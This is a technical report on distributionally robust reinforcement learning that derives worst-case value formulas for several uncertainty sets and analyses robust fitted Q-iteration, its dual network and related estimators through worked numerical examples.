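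Such a set can miss differences in risk between actions, as in the example of the robot choosing between a fast and a slow route. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, the fast route is worth about 50, the same as with a 1% chance of a fall at each step. But the set allows the same chance of a fall on the slow route, whose value drops from 80 to about 40. The robust policy therefore still takes the fast route, which is the wrong choice if only that route is dangerous. Neither the deterministic nominal model nor the radius contains the information needed to detect this error.

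For contamination sets, the identity holds whether or not transitions are deterministic. A contamination set contains every mixture (1 − ρ)P° + ρq, where q is any distribution at all. The worst q puts all its probability on the lowest-value state, so

worst case = (1 − ρ)E[V] + ρ min V

The contamination formula leaves nothing to optimise. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this formula, which is linear in P°, with the worst-case expectations over other common uncertainty sets, which are nonlinear in P°. In the example, ρ = 0.2 gives 0.8 × 6.8 = 5.44. Total variation gives 4.8 at the same radius because it takes probability from the best outcomes first, while contamination takes it from all outcomes in proportion to their probability under P°. Every model in the contamination set also lies in the total variation ball of the same radius.

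Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that lowering the discount factor from γ to (1 − ρ)γ is equivalent to planning for the worst model in a contamination set, up to a constant in the values. They address error from limited data, so they let ρ shrink roughly as the inverse square root of the number of records. The same equivalence holds for changed dynamics, but more data is then no reason to shrink ρ.

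Some of the discounting effect remains with total variation sets and random transitions. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* considers tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. It shows that the robust values of any two states differ by at most (1 − (1 − ρ)^H)/ρ. This bound is the sum of H rewards of 1 with discount factor 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.2, the difference cannot exceed 5, however long the task is.

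### Kullback-Leibler and chi-square sets

The general dual also covers these two sets. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, f*(u) = exp(u − 1). Here, η is the number that drops out, because the best η for a given λ has an explicit formula. Substituting it leaves

worst case = max over λ > 0 of −λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] − λρ

The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−V/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so bad outcomes become more likely. At radius 0.1, the best λ in the example is about 9.25. The probabilities of 10, 6 and 0 become about 0.32, 0.30 and 0.38, and the worst-case expectation is about 5.01.

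For chi-square sets, whose radius is written δ, the conjugate f*(u) is (u + 2)₊²/4 − 1. Shifting η as before and solving for the best λ gives the form that Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, start from:

worst case = max over η of η − √(1 + δ) × √E[(η − V)₊²]

With δ = 0.2, the best η in the example is about 15.3 and the worst-case expectation is about 5.09. This η is larger than every next-state value, so it can't be interpreted as a quantile of those values, unlike the η for total variation.

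*Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) gives an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret. It caps V at some level α, takes the mean of the capped values, and subtracts √δ times their standard deviation. It then picks the α that gives the largest result. In the example, the best α leaves V uncapped. The mean is 6.8 and the variance is 14.56, so the worst case is 6.8 − √(0.2 × 14.56) ≈ 5.09. A chi-square set therefore penalises variance, at least for small radii. *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) traces both the Kullback-Leibler and the chi-square duals to Iyengar's 2005 paper.

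Both formulas use only averages under P°, but they take the logarithm or square root of the average, so a single transition does not give an unbiased estimate. This makes learning from data harder with these sets than with total variation sets.

With either set, the adversary can use only next states that have positive probability under P°. If an action has one certain successor s', its worst case is V(s') for any radius. In a fully deterministic system, a Kullback-Leibler or chi-square set therefore contains only P°, and the robust policy is the ordinary one. Mandal and colleagues choose chi-square sets for problems where this restriction makes sense, such as those where known disturbances or actuator failures become more or less frequent but no new kind of transition appears.

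### Wasserstein and Sinkhorn sets

The sets discussed so far do not account for how similar two states are, so moving probability to a state a millimetre away counts as much as moving it to the other end of the room. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far probability moves. It is the smallest average distance between x and y over all plans that move probability from points x, distributed according to one model, to points y, distributed according to the other.

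The same price argument gives its dual. With a price λ on distance, each nominal next state x can move to whichever y minimises its value plus the cost of the move:

worst case = max over λ ≥ 0 of E[min over y of V(y) + λ‖x − y‖] − λρ

Suppose that the example's only states, worth 10, 6 and 0, lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. With a radius of 0.2, the expectation falls most when 0.2 of probability moves from the state worth 6 to the state worth 0, which lowers the value by 6 per unit of distance. The worst-case expectation is then 5.6. Under total variation, the probability would come from the state worth 10, but here that state is two units from the state worth 0, so moving its probability there lowers the value by only 5 per unit of distance.

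The formula perturbs the next state itself, so it connects changes in dynamics with errors in the state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020) derives this connection from the duality. A Wasserstein set lowers the expectation only slightly when values change slowly from one state to the next. If V changes by at most K per unit of distance, the worst-case expectation is at most Kρ below the nominal one.

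The minimum over y is a search over the whole state space for every next state, which is difficult when states are continuous. Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, use the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term to the transport cost with some weight τ > 0. The term depends on a prior distribution ν over states that the user chooses. It turns the hard minimum into a smooth one:

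worst case = max over λ > 0 of −λτ E[log E_ν[exp(−(V(y) + λ‖x − y‖)/(λτ))]] − λρ

Here, E_ν averages over states y drawn from ν. As τ approaches zero, the smooth minimum approaches the lowest value among the states that ν can produce. The average under P° is outside the logarithm, so one recorded next state is enough to estimate it. The average inside the logarithm uses draws from ν, which require no further interaction with the system. Lu and colleagues contrast this with the Kullback-Leibler dual, which requires several next states from the same state and action to estimate.

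The prior ν also determines which states the adversary can use, because no model in the set can give positive probability to a state that has zero probability under ν. The Sinkhorn distance from P° to itself is usually not zero, so the radius must exceed a certain minimum or the set will be empty.

### A penalty instead of a bound

A different formulation drops the radius and lets the adversary choose any model, but penalises its distance from P°. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this version for factor models, with a penalty of σ times the total variation distance. For a single next-state distribution, the inner problem is to minimise the expected value plus the penalty.

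Its dual follows from the earlier derivation with λ fixed at σ and the term −λρ removed. The bound is then η − E[(η − V)₊], which is the average of V capped at η. It increases with η, and the condition λ ≥ η − min V limits η to min V + σ. So

penalised worst case = E[min(V, min V + σ)]

With a lowest value of zero and σ = 8, the example gives 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.8. The adversary moves all the probability from the state worth 10, because each unit moved lowers the expected value by 10 and adds a penalty of only 8. It moves none from the state worth 6. If σ were 10 or more, moving probability would not benefit the adversary, and the result would be the nominal average of 6.8.

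The penalty removes the search over η. However, the user loses the guarantee over a stated set of models, since the adversary may move any distance from P° if this lowers the expected value by more than the added penalty. Subtracting σρ from the penalised worst case and maximising over σ recovers the worst case with radius ρ. For ρ = 0.2, the maximising σ is 10, which gives 6.8 − 10 × 0.2 = 4.8. Fixing λ turns the other duals into penalty versions in the same way.

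### Comparing the sets

The table gives the worst-case expected next value for the gamble between 10, 6 and 0. The gamble's nominal average is 6.8, and no state has a value below 0.

| Set | Size | Worst case in the example | Next states that P° rules out | Worst case with one certain successor worth V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, full ball | ρ = 0.2 | 4.80 | Allowed | (1 − ρ)V |
| Total variation, reweighting only | ρ = 0.2 | 4.80 | Not allowed | V |
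| Contamination | ρ = 0.2 | 5.44 | Allowed | (1 − ρ)V |
| Kullback-Leibler | ρ = 0.1 | 5.01 | Not allowed | V |
| Chi-square | δ = 0.2 | 5.09 | Not allowed | V |
| Wasserstein, states on a line | ρ = 0.2 | 5.60 | Allowed, at a cost that grows with distance | Depends on the values of nearby states |
| Sinkhorn | Depends on τ and ν | Depends on τ and ν | Allowed where ν has probability | Depends on τ and ν |
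| Total variation penalty | σ = 8 | 5.80 | Allowed | The smaller of V and σ |

The same radius can imply different levels of caution under different distances. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines total variation, chi-square, Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein sets from one template and changes only the distance, so their radii are not directly comparable. In the example, a radius of 0.2 gives a worst-case expectation of 4.80 with total variation, 5.09 with chi-square and 4.24 with Kullback-Leibler. The adversary can put all the probability on the state worth 0 once the radius reaches 0.8 for total variation, 4 for chi-square and 1.61 for Kullback-Leibler.

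Papers that use total variation distance can scale the radius differently. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* uses half the radius in its total variation formula, so a radius of 0.4 there corresponds to 0.2 in this report. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) likewise describes a set that uses |t − 1| without the factor of one half.

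Radii that give the same worst-case expectation on one example need not do so on another. Radii of 0.2 for total variation, about 0.275 for chi-square and about 0.124 for Kullback-Leibler all give 4.8 for the gamble. Suppose instead that an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.99 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.01. In the worst case, the probability of the bad outcome rises to 21% under total variation, about 9% under Kullback-Leibler and about 6% under chi-square, which gives expectations of 7.9, 9.1 and 9.4. Kullback-Leibler and chi-square measure changes relative to the nominal probability, so the same increase in probability uses much more of the radius when the event is rare. Total variation therefore gives more protection here to a user who worries that rare failures may become frequent, while the other two reduce the expectation less and suit a user who trusts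 the nominal estimate of rare events.

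## Robust fitted Q-iteration with a dual network

With the total variation dual, an algorithm must find one number η for each state and action, and the best η changes in every round because the Q-function changes. In a small table, the algorithm can find each η separately. With continuous states, there are infinitely many to find, and most state-action pairs occur only once in a dataset, which is not enough to estimate an average. Panaganti and colleagues solved this problem in 2022 with robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), which trains a second function, the dual network g, to output a good η for any state and action. *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (2024) extends the method to a mix of recorded and new data. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) extends it to learners that collect their own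 data, and *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends it to several agents.

### One minimisation over functions

Fix a Q-function and write V(s') for max Q(s',a'). With a lowest value of zero, the dual problem for one state and action is to minimise

ℓ(s,a,η) = E[(η − V(s'))₊] − (1 − ρ)η

where the average is over next states under P°. This is the earlier dual formula with its sign reversed, so the smallest ℓ is minus the worst-case expected next value. For the gamble between 10, 6 and 0 with ρ = 0.2, the smallest ℓ is −4.8, at η = 10.

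Let μ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, and let E_μ denote an average over it. The interchange rule states that

min over functions g of E_μ[ℓ(s,a,g(s,a))] = E_μ[min over η of ℓ(s,a,η)]

The right-hand side minimises over η separately for each pair (s,a), while the left-hand side minimises once over functions g. No function can make the left side smaller than the right, because g(s,a) is one candidate for η at each pair. The function that returns the minimising η at every pair makes the two sides equal.

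The rule requires this function to belong to the family over which the left side minimises. Panaganti and colleagues use a theorem from a textbook by Rockafellar and Wets, which requires ℓ to be continuous in η and the family to be "decomposable". Roughly, a family is decomposable if replacing a member's values on any subset of pairs with those of another bounded function gives another member. Rectangularity similarly lets the adversary choose separately for each state and action. The theorem also shows that a minimising g must return a best η at every pair, except on a set of zero probability under μ. The loss therefore does not constrain g at pairs that never occur in the data.

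Neural networks of a fixed size are not decomposable, since changing a weight to improve g at one state-action pair also changes g at others. Panaganti and colleagues therefore assume that for every Q-function in the Q-function class, the best available g has a mean loss within ε_dual of the true minimum.

The gap matters if the network cannot distinguish pairs that need different values of η. Suppose half the data come from the gamble and half from the action that always leads to a state worth 6.8. The best values of η are 10 and 6.8, and the minimum mean loss is (−4.8 − 5.44)/2 = −5.12. If g had to be constant, its best value would be 10, with a mean loss of −4.8. The gap is only 0.32, but using the constant lowers the safer action's robust target from 5.90 to 5.32, the same as the gamble's.

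Smoothness is less of a problem. If the gamble's chance of reaching the state worth 10 drops from just above 0.2 to just below 0.2 between neighbouring states, the best η jumps from 10 to 6. A smooth network cannot reproduce this jump, but near the jump every η between 6 and 10 has almost the same loss, so a gradual transition adds little loss.

### The loss as quantile regression

For a dataset of N transitions, the dual loss is the mean

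L(g) = (1/N) Σ [(g(s,a) − max Q(s',a'))₊ − (1 − ρ)g(s,a)]

Up to a constant, minimising it is quantile regression, a standard way to predict a chosen quantile instead of a mean. Quantile regression at level 1 − ρ charges 1 − ρ for each unit by which the prediction is too low and ρ for each unit by which it is too high. Since (V − g)₊ = V − g + (g − V)₊, this charge is

(1 − ρ)(V − g)₊ + ρ(g − V)₊ = (g − V)₊ − (1 − ρ)g + (1 − ρ)V

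The last term does not contain g, so both losses have the same minimisers.

With ρ = 0.2, a transition pushes g up with weight 0.8 if its next-state value is above g, and down with weight 0.2 if it is below. The pushes balance when 80% of the values lie below g. Because their strength does not depend on the distance to g, a few extreme values have little influence. With ρ = 0.5, the radius that a grid search by Panaganti and colleagues selected for two of their three simulated tasks, the dual network estimates the median next-state value.

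A dual network that is too flexible causes a different error. If every pair occurs only once, the network could memorise each transition's own next-state value, which has the same effect as choosing η after seeing s'. The gamble's mean target would be 5.90 instead of 5.32, as with a contamination set. The training loss would fall to −5.44, below the true minimum of −4.8, and only held-out transitions would show that g had overfitted. The dual network must therefore pool similar pairs but still distinguish those that need different values of η.

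### The algorithm compared with FQI

Once RFQI has fitted g, the target for each transition is

r + γ[(1 − ρ)g(s,a) − (g(s,a) − max Q(s',a'))₊]

The table sets the full algorithm beside FQI. Q_k is the Q-function after k rounds.

| Step | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A dataset and a class of Q-functions | The same, plus a class of dual functions and a radius ρ |
| Start | Q₀ = 0 everywhere | The same |
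| Fit the dual | No such step | Choose g_k to minimise the dual loss for Q_k |
| Compute targets | r + γ max Q_k(s',a') | r + γ[(1 − ρ)g_k(s,a) − (g_k(s,a) − max Q_k(s',a'))₊] |
| Fit the next Q-function | Least squares on the targets | The same |
| Repeat | Return to the targets | Return to the dual step |
| Final policy | Pick the action with the highest Q-value | The same |

RFQI thus adds one regression per round and changes the formula for the targets.

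The robust target is easier to interpret in the equivalent form

r + γ[min(max Q(s',a'), g(s,a)) − ρg(s,a)]

The update caps the next-state value at g and then subtracts ρg, regardless of which next state was reached. If ρ = 0, any g at least as large as every possible next-state value is optimal. The cap then has no effect, nothing is subtracted, and the target is the same as in FQI.

### One update by hand

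Suppose ten transitions record the gamble, each with a reward of 1. Five lead to the state worth 10, three to the state worth 6 and two to the state worth 0. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, the dual losses are the negatives of the dual formula's values given earlier: −3.6 at g = 6, −4.8 at g = 10 and −4.4 at g = 12. The dual step minimizes the loss, so it picks g = 10. The next table gives the targets for that choice and for a poor one.

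| Next-state value | Share of transitions | FQI target | RFQI target, g = 10 | RFQI target, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 8.2 | 5.32 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 5.32 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.08 |
| Mean | | 7.12 | 5.32 | 4.24 |

With g = 10, the cap affects no transitions, so every robust target is the FQI target minus γρg = 1.8. Their mean, 5.32, matches the direct solution of the inner problem. With g = 6, the cap lowers the best outcome to 6 and the update subtracts only 1.08, but the mean falls to 4.24.

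The target of −0.8 is correct even though no state has a negative value, because only the mean of the targets represents a value. Clipping the negative targets at zero would raise that mean to 5.48. FQI implementations usually set the target of a final transition to its reward alone, which is also wrong here. If the two transitions to the state worth 0 ended their episodes, this rule would give them a target of 1 and raise the mean to 5.68. Their targets should instead come from the robust formula with a next-state value of zero.

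### Why one sampled next state is enough

After the dual step, g(s,a) is a fixed number for each state and action, so each recorded transition gives an unbiased estimate of the target, as it does for any fixed η. Least squares pools these estimates across similar state-action pairs and does not require two next states from the same pair.

The Kullback-Leibler dual contains the term −λ log E[exp(−V/λ)]. If a single sample replaces the expectation, the logarithm and exponential cancel, leaving V(s'). Averaging over many transitions would then value the gamble at 6.8 − λρ, which is largest as λ approaches zero. The result would be the nominal value of 6.8, with no protection against changed dynamics.

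*Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related argument for linear function classes. Ordinary regression on next-state values is enough with total variation, but with Kullback-Leibler divergence the algorithm must regress an exponential of those values and then take a logarithm, which can amplify the approximation error by a factor that grows exponentially with task length.

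### Errors in the dual network

In the worked update, a poor g lowered the mean target. For a fixed Q, an error in g can never raise the expected target, because every η gives a lower bound on the worst case. The expected target is r − γℓ(s,a,g(s,a)), so its shortfall from the correct robust target, with the minimum taken over η, is

γ[ℓ(s,a,g(s,a)) − min ℓ(s,a,η)]

For g = 6 in the example, this is 0.9 × (4.8 − 3.6) = 1.08, the difference between 5.32 and 4.24.

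Panaganti and colleagues use this property in their error analysis. Because the shortfall is never negative, its mean over the data equals γ times the amount by which the mean dual loss exceeds its minimum. The dual network's training loss therefore measures the error in the targets, in the same units as the Q-values. The minimum is unknown in practice, but we can still compare two dual networks on held-out transitions. If one network's loss is 0.5 lower, its expected targets are on average 0.5γ higher and closer to the correct ones.

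An underestimate in one round also cannot cause an overestimate in the next, because lowering a next-state value never raises the target. If the least-squares fits were exact, RFQI with an imperfect g would never give a higher Q-value than RFQI with a perfect one. But the underestimates can build up. If ℓ exceeds its minimum by at most ε at every pair, the final Q-values may be too low by as much as γε/(1 − γ), which is 9.9 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1.

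Ordinary regression errors can be positive or negative, and the maximum over next actions tends to select the positive ones, which makes Q-values too high. RFQI shares this problem with FQI, and the dual network does not add to it.

A low estimate can still lead to a bad policy, because choosing a policy means comparing actions, and the shortfall can differ between them. If g is correct for the gamble but 11 instead of 6.8 for the safer action, the safer action's target falls from 5.90 to 5.14, and the gamble looks better at 5.32.

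The argument also assumes that g does not depend on the particular next states used in the targets. A dual network that has memorised those next states violates this assumption, which is how the overfitted network described earlier could produce a mean target of 5.90. Panaganti and colleagues' proof bounds the sampling error for all functions in the two classes at once, so the bound also covers a g fitted to the same data.

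### The fail-state assumption

The formulas above contain no search for the lowest state value because that value is known to be zero. For RFQI, Panaganti and colleagues assume that there is a fail-state, an absorbing state with zero reward, and that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no other state has a lower value.

Without the assumption, the dual loss would be the mean of

(g − V(s'))₊ − g + ρ(g − min V)₊

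and the same extra term would appear in the target. Besides being costly, a search for min V would be unreliable, since the lowest output of a neural network may come from a state far from any data, where the network is simply wrong. With min V = 0 and g ≥ 0, the last term becomes ρg, which combines with −g to give −(1 − ρ)g. RFQI starts from Q₀ = 0, and the exact robust update keeps the fail-state at zero in every round, so the assumption remains consistent throughout.

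The fail-state also reduces the data that the method needs. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* uses a two-state task to show what can happen without one. The good state gives a reward of 1 and, under P°, always leads back to itself. The bad state gives a reward of 0, and one of its actions is more likely than the other to lead back to the good state. In the worst model, the system moves from the good state to the bad one with probability ρ. A learner that starts in the good state and collects its own data under P° never sees the bad state, so it cannot learn which action is better there. In a fail-state, by contrast, the action makes no difference and the value is already known.

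A fixed dataset can include the bad state, which removes that difficulty. RFQI would still use the wrong lowest value, but with exact updates this error would lower both states' values equally and would not change how the actions rank, as in the bus engine example.

Adding a fail-state to a task changes the robust problem when ρ is positive, because the adversary can send the system to the new state. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* shows that the addition is harmless when ρ = 0, since no action ever leads there.

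### Tasks where zero is not the lowest value

Panaganti and colleagues consider the assumption mild, and it suits many walking tasks, but it does not fit tasks with negative rewards. In FetchReachDense, a robot-arm task, the reward is minus the distance to a goal, so zero is the best possible value rather than the worst. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of 17 robust learning algorithms that includes RFQI, lists a reference return of −8.42 for a random policy on this task.

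On such a task, the RFQI formula can produce a supposed worst case that is better than the nominal value, because it treats a jump to a state worth zero as the worst possible event. Suppose an action always leads to a state worth −5, and ρ = 0.2. If g may be negative, the best g is −5 and the supposed worst case is 0.8 × (−5) = −4. If g cannot be negative, as in the class that Panaganti and colleagues analyse, the best g is 0 and the target is r + γ × (−5). This is the ordinary FQI target, so the method offers no protection.

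Other tasks are less clear-cut. Chen and colleagues list random-policy returns of about −280 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, −214 for a lunar lander and −57 for a robot hand that opens a door. Rewards in these tasks can therefore be negative, which violates the assumption as stated. The lowest robust value under a good policy might still be positive, because a good policy does much better than a random one. HalfCheetah is also one of the three tasks on which Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI.

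Adding a constant to every reward can make all of them non-negative. In a task that never ends, this raises all values equally and leaves the ordinary optimal policy unchanged. If episodes can end early, however, the constant also rewards the policy for making them last longer, so a lander might hover instead of landing.

### The practical version

The algorithm in the table minimises both losses over the full dataset in every round and compares all actions in each next state, and neither step is practical with large networks and continuous actions. For their experiments, Panaganti and colleagues modified two existing methods for learning from recorded data, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) and Pessimistic Q-learning (PQL), which they regard as practical versions of FQI with neural networks.

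Both methods address overestimation in the maximum over next actions. When an action never occurs in the data, the Q-network must extrapolate its value, and the maximum favours actions whose estimates are too high. The practical version of RFQI therefore considers only actions similar to recorded ones. A variational autoencoder trained on the recorded state-action pairs generates candidate actions for a given state, and a small adjustment network can shift each candidate by a limited amount.

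Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch of 1,000 transitions and update the generative model on it.
2. Generate and adjust candidate actions for each next state. Score every candidate with slowly updated copies of two Q-networks, as 0.75 times the lower output plus 0.25 times the higher one. The best score is V(s').
3. Update the dual network on the dual loss, using these values of V(s').
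4. Compute the robust targets and update both Q-networks towards them.
5. Update the adjustment network to favour actions with higher Q-values, and move the slow copies 0.5% of the way towards the current networks.

RFQI differs from BCQ and PQL only in the dual update and the formula for the targets. FQI and RFQI also share their other settings in the experiments, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of the robust target.

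The dual network has two hidden layers of 64 units, while each Q-network has layers of 400 and 300. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables and 3 action variables, the dual network has about 5,200 parameters and each Q-network about 127,000, so the robust part adds little computation. Training runs for 500,000 iterations with γ = 0.99, and the radius is chosen by grid search between 0.2 and 0.6. Chen and colleagues use the same general design in their library, with a dual variable fitted on each batch.

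This version differs from the analysed algorithm in several ways, so the error bound that Panaganti and colleagues prove does not apply to it directly. The dual network takes small update steps while the Q-function keeps changing, so it never reaches the minimum of its loss for the current Q-function. While Q-values are rising, g will tend to lag below the correct quantile. By the one-sided argument, this lag alone makes the expected targets too low, though the effect should fade as the Q-values settle.

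The algorithm also uses the same minibatch to update g and then to compute the targets. This could push the targets in the other direction if g fits those next states too closely. A small network and small updates limit the risk. A robust algorithm for teams of agents in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* instead draws a second minibatch for the value update.

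The analysed algorithm searches for the best robust policy over all actions and relies on coverage to make their values reliable. Restricting the actions changes this problem, because the practical version searches for a good robust policy only among those that act much like the recorded data. If the action that would best withstand a change in the dynamics is rare in the data, the generative model may never generate it, whatever the radius.

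The weighting of the two Q-networks makes the value estimates more conservative, independently of the uncertainty set. If their estimates for an action are 10 and 8, the update uses 8.5 instead of the average of 9. This penalises disagreement between the networks, which tends to be larger where data are scarce. The FQI baseline has the same penalty, so it should not favour either method in a comparison. However, the Q-values that the practical version learns reflect this penalty as well as the worst case at radius ρ.

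The published pseudocode also has no step that fixes the value of a fail-state at zero, limits the range of g, or treats the end of an episode separately. Whether the learned values satisfy the fail-state assumption therefore depends on the task and the implementation.

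## Learning the dual for other uncertainty sets and data sources

RFQI can learn from single transitions because the total variation dual is a plain average once η is fixed. The chi-square and Kullback-Leibler duals lack this property, so the same procedure gives wrong targets for them. RFQI also assumes a fixed dataset, but a learner with a simulator can choose what data to collect next. Researchers have worked on both limitations, mostly by keeping the dual function and changing what it outputs or how the algorithm uses it.

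### The bias from a single next state

For a chi-square set of radius δ, the dual objective is η − √(1 + δ) × √E[(η − V)₊²]. When only one next state is recorded, the obvious estimate replaces the expectation with the single squared shortfall (η − V)₊², whose square root is (η − V)₊.

For the gamble between 10, 6 and 0 with δ = 0.2 and η = 10, the shortfalls are 0, 4 and 10. Their mean square is 0.3 × 16 + 0.2 × 100 = 24.8, and its square root is 4.98. The average of the single-sample roots is 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.2. The correct objective is therefore 10 − 1.095 × 4.98 = 4.55, while the single-sample estimates average 10 − 1.095 × 3.2 = 6.49.

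The error always makes the targets too high, because an average of roots never exceeds the root of the average. Least squares reproduces this bias because it averages the targets. This makes the error more harmful than one in RFQI's dual network, which lowers the expected target.

If η is also trained to maximise the biased objective, it converges to 10 and the gamble is valued at 6.49. The nominal average is 6.8 and the correct worst case is 5.09, so the value falls by only about 18% of the intended reduction. In general, the biased maximum is the mean of the worst 1/√(1 + δ) share of outcomes, here the worst 91%. Training would run smoothly and produce a mildly cautious policy, with no sign that the effective uncertainty set was much smaller than the one specified.

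Sampling more next states from the same state and action reduces the bias, but a dataset with continuous states rarely contains more than one. Averaging two squared shortfalls before taking the root raises the expected root from 3.2 to 3.94, and averaging four raises it to 4.48.

### Many next states from a simulator

A simulator that can start from any state and action can generate as many next states as needed. Multilevel Monte Carlo uses them to remove the bias. In the example, going from one sample to two raises the expected root by 0.74, and going from two to four raises it by another 0.54. The later doublings together raise it the rest of the way to 4.98.

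The method estimates this infinite sum from one randomly chosen term. It draws a level N from a geometric distribution and generates 2^(N+1) next states. It computes the estimate from the whole sample, subtracts the average of the estimates from the two halves, and divides the difference by the probability of drawing that N. Adding the result to a single-sample estimate gives the right answer on average. The procedure works for the worst-case expectation, including the search over η, which is biased if the same few samples select and evaluate η.

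The estimator's expected number of samples can be infinite. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* points out that earlier versions of the estimator set the parameter of the geometric distribution below 1/2 to guarantee convergence. With a parameter of 0.4, each level is 0.6 times as likely as the one before but needs twice as many samples, so its contribution to the expected number is 1.2 times as large and the sum over levels diverges. The paper adds a threshold, above which the estimator takes a simpler form that needs fewer samples. This makes the expected number finite but introduces a bias, which shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises.

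The resulting algorithm covers total variation, chi-square and Kullback-Leibler sets, and also uncertainty about rewards. But it stores Q-values in a table and needs new samples of the next state for any state-action pair on demand, which neither a recorded dataset nor a physical robot can provide.

### Tracking moments along one run

Mandal and colleagues describe a tabular method by Liang and colleagues that needs only one continuing run. It improves η by following the slope of the dual objective,

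1 − √(1 + δ) × E[(η − V)₊] / √E[(η − V)₊²]

Each average can be estimated by itself, so the algorithm keeps running estimates of both and takes the root only after pooling many visits to the same state-action pair. At η = 10 in the example, the slope is 1 − 1.095 × 3.2/4.98 = 0.30, so η should rise, and it settles at about 15.3. The updates run on three time scales, with the averages changing fastest, η next and the Q-values slowest, so the Q-values barely move while the averages settle.

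The ratio is undefined when η is at or below the lowest possible next-state value, because both averages are then zero. As η rises past that value, the slope drops abruptly from 1 to 1 − √((1 + δ)p), where p is the probability of the lowest value. For the gamble, the slope drops from 1 to 0.51 at η = 0, which is far from the best η.

But if p exceeds 1/(1 + δ), the slope turns from positive to negative at the jump, so the best η lies exactly where the formula breaks down. With δ = 0.2, this happens when the worst outcome has a probability above 0.83, which includes every action whose next state is certain. Simulated robots often have nearly deterministic dynamics, so such cases aren't rare. Mandal and colleagues note that the convergence proof assumes a regularity condition that these cases can violate. The proof also gives no error bound after a finite number of steps, and only experiments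 support the version with neural networks.

### A second learned function for the scale

Mandal and colleagues remove the square root before any sampling takes place. They use the identity

√z = min over u > 0 of z/(2u) + u/2

where the minimum is at u = √z. Substituting it into the dual gives

worst case = max over η and u > 0 of η − (√(1 + δ)/2) × (E[(η − V)₊²]/u + u)

For fixed η and u, this is a plain average, so one transition gives an unbiased estimate. In the example, the best pair is η ≈ 15.3 and u ≈ 9.35. With these values, next states worth 10, 6 and 0 contribute 8.55, 5.11 and −3.56, and their probability-weighted average is the correct 5.09.

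The method also restores the one-sided error of RFQI. A wrong u overstates the root, so every choice of η and u gives a lower bound on the worst case. The overstatement is moderate when u is near its correct value, reaching 25% when u is half or twice that value.

The new variable, u = 2√(1 + δ) × λ, is a constant multiple of λ, the general dual's second multiplier. The square root appeared only when the derivation eliminated λ, so the algorithm avoids the bias by learning u instead of eliminating λ.

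The updates divide by u and u², and u should approach zero when the next state is nearly certain. Mandal and colleagues therefore impose a floor, u ≥ ℓ. The floor has no effect when the correct u is at least ℓ. Otherwise it lowers the worst-case expectation by at most √(1 + δ) × ℓ/2, which is 0.055 for δ = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.1. When the next state is certain, the reduction is 0.009. A lower floor reduces this bias but makes the updates noisier and magnifies the effect of errors in the fitted u.

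The algorithm works in blocks, each with a frozen Q-function. It first uses some transitions to learn η and u as functions of state and action by gradient steps. Each step raises u if the squared shortfall exceeds u² and lowers it otherwise. The algorithm then freezes both functions, computes targets for later transitions, and fits the Q-function to them by regression. RFQI follows the same order, but here the targets come from different transitions than the dual fit, which limits the harm if a dual function overfits its data.

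All three functions depend linearly on their parameters. For u, the algorithm adds a positive semidefinite quadratic form in the features to ℓ, so u can't fall below ℓ. The dual objective is then concave in all its parameters, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a poor local optimum.

The error bound assumes that a fixed policy generates the data, that the influence of the starting state decays exponentially, and that the data vary in every direction of the Q-feature space. It doesn't require the update to remain a contraction after the linear fit. The frozen blocks allow the proof to use the contraction of the exact robust operator, with separate error terms for the three function classes. The theory doesn't cover the Pendulum test, which uses neural networks.

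Mandal and colleagues also discuss work by Zhou and colleagues, who changed the uncertainty set to suit the estimator. One of their sets gives targets that can be estimated without bias from several simulated next states per state-action pair. Another measures distance in terms of the features and needs no second sample. Both sets avoid the bias, but the user must accept a set chosen partly for convenience.

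### Kullback-Leibler sets and neural networks

Keeping both multipliers also works for Kullback-Leibler sets. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* gives the dual function two outputs, λ(s,a) and η(s,a), and applies the interchange rule to the pair. For a Kullback-Leibler set of radius ρ, the loss is the mean over transitions of

λρ − η + λ exp((η − V)/λ − 1)

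and the target is the reward minus γ times the same expression. There is no logarithm of an average, so a network can train on single transitions in minibatches.

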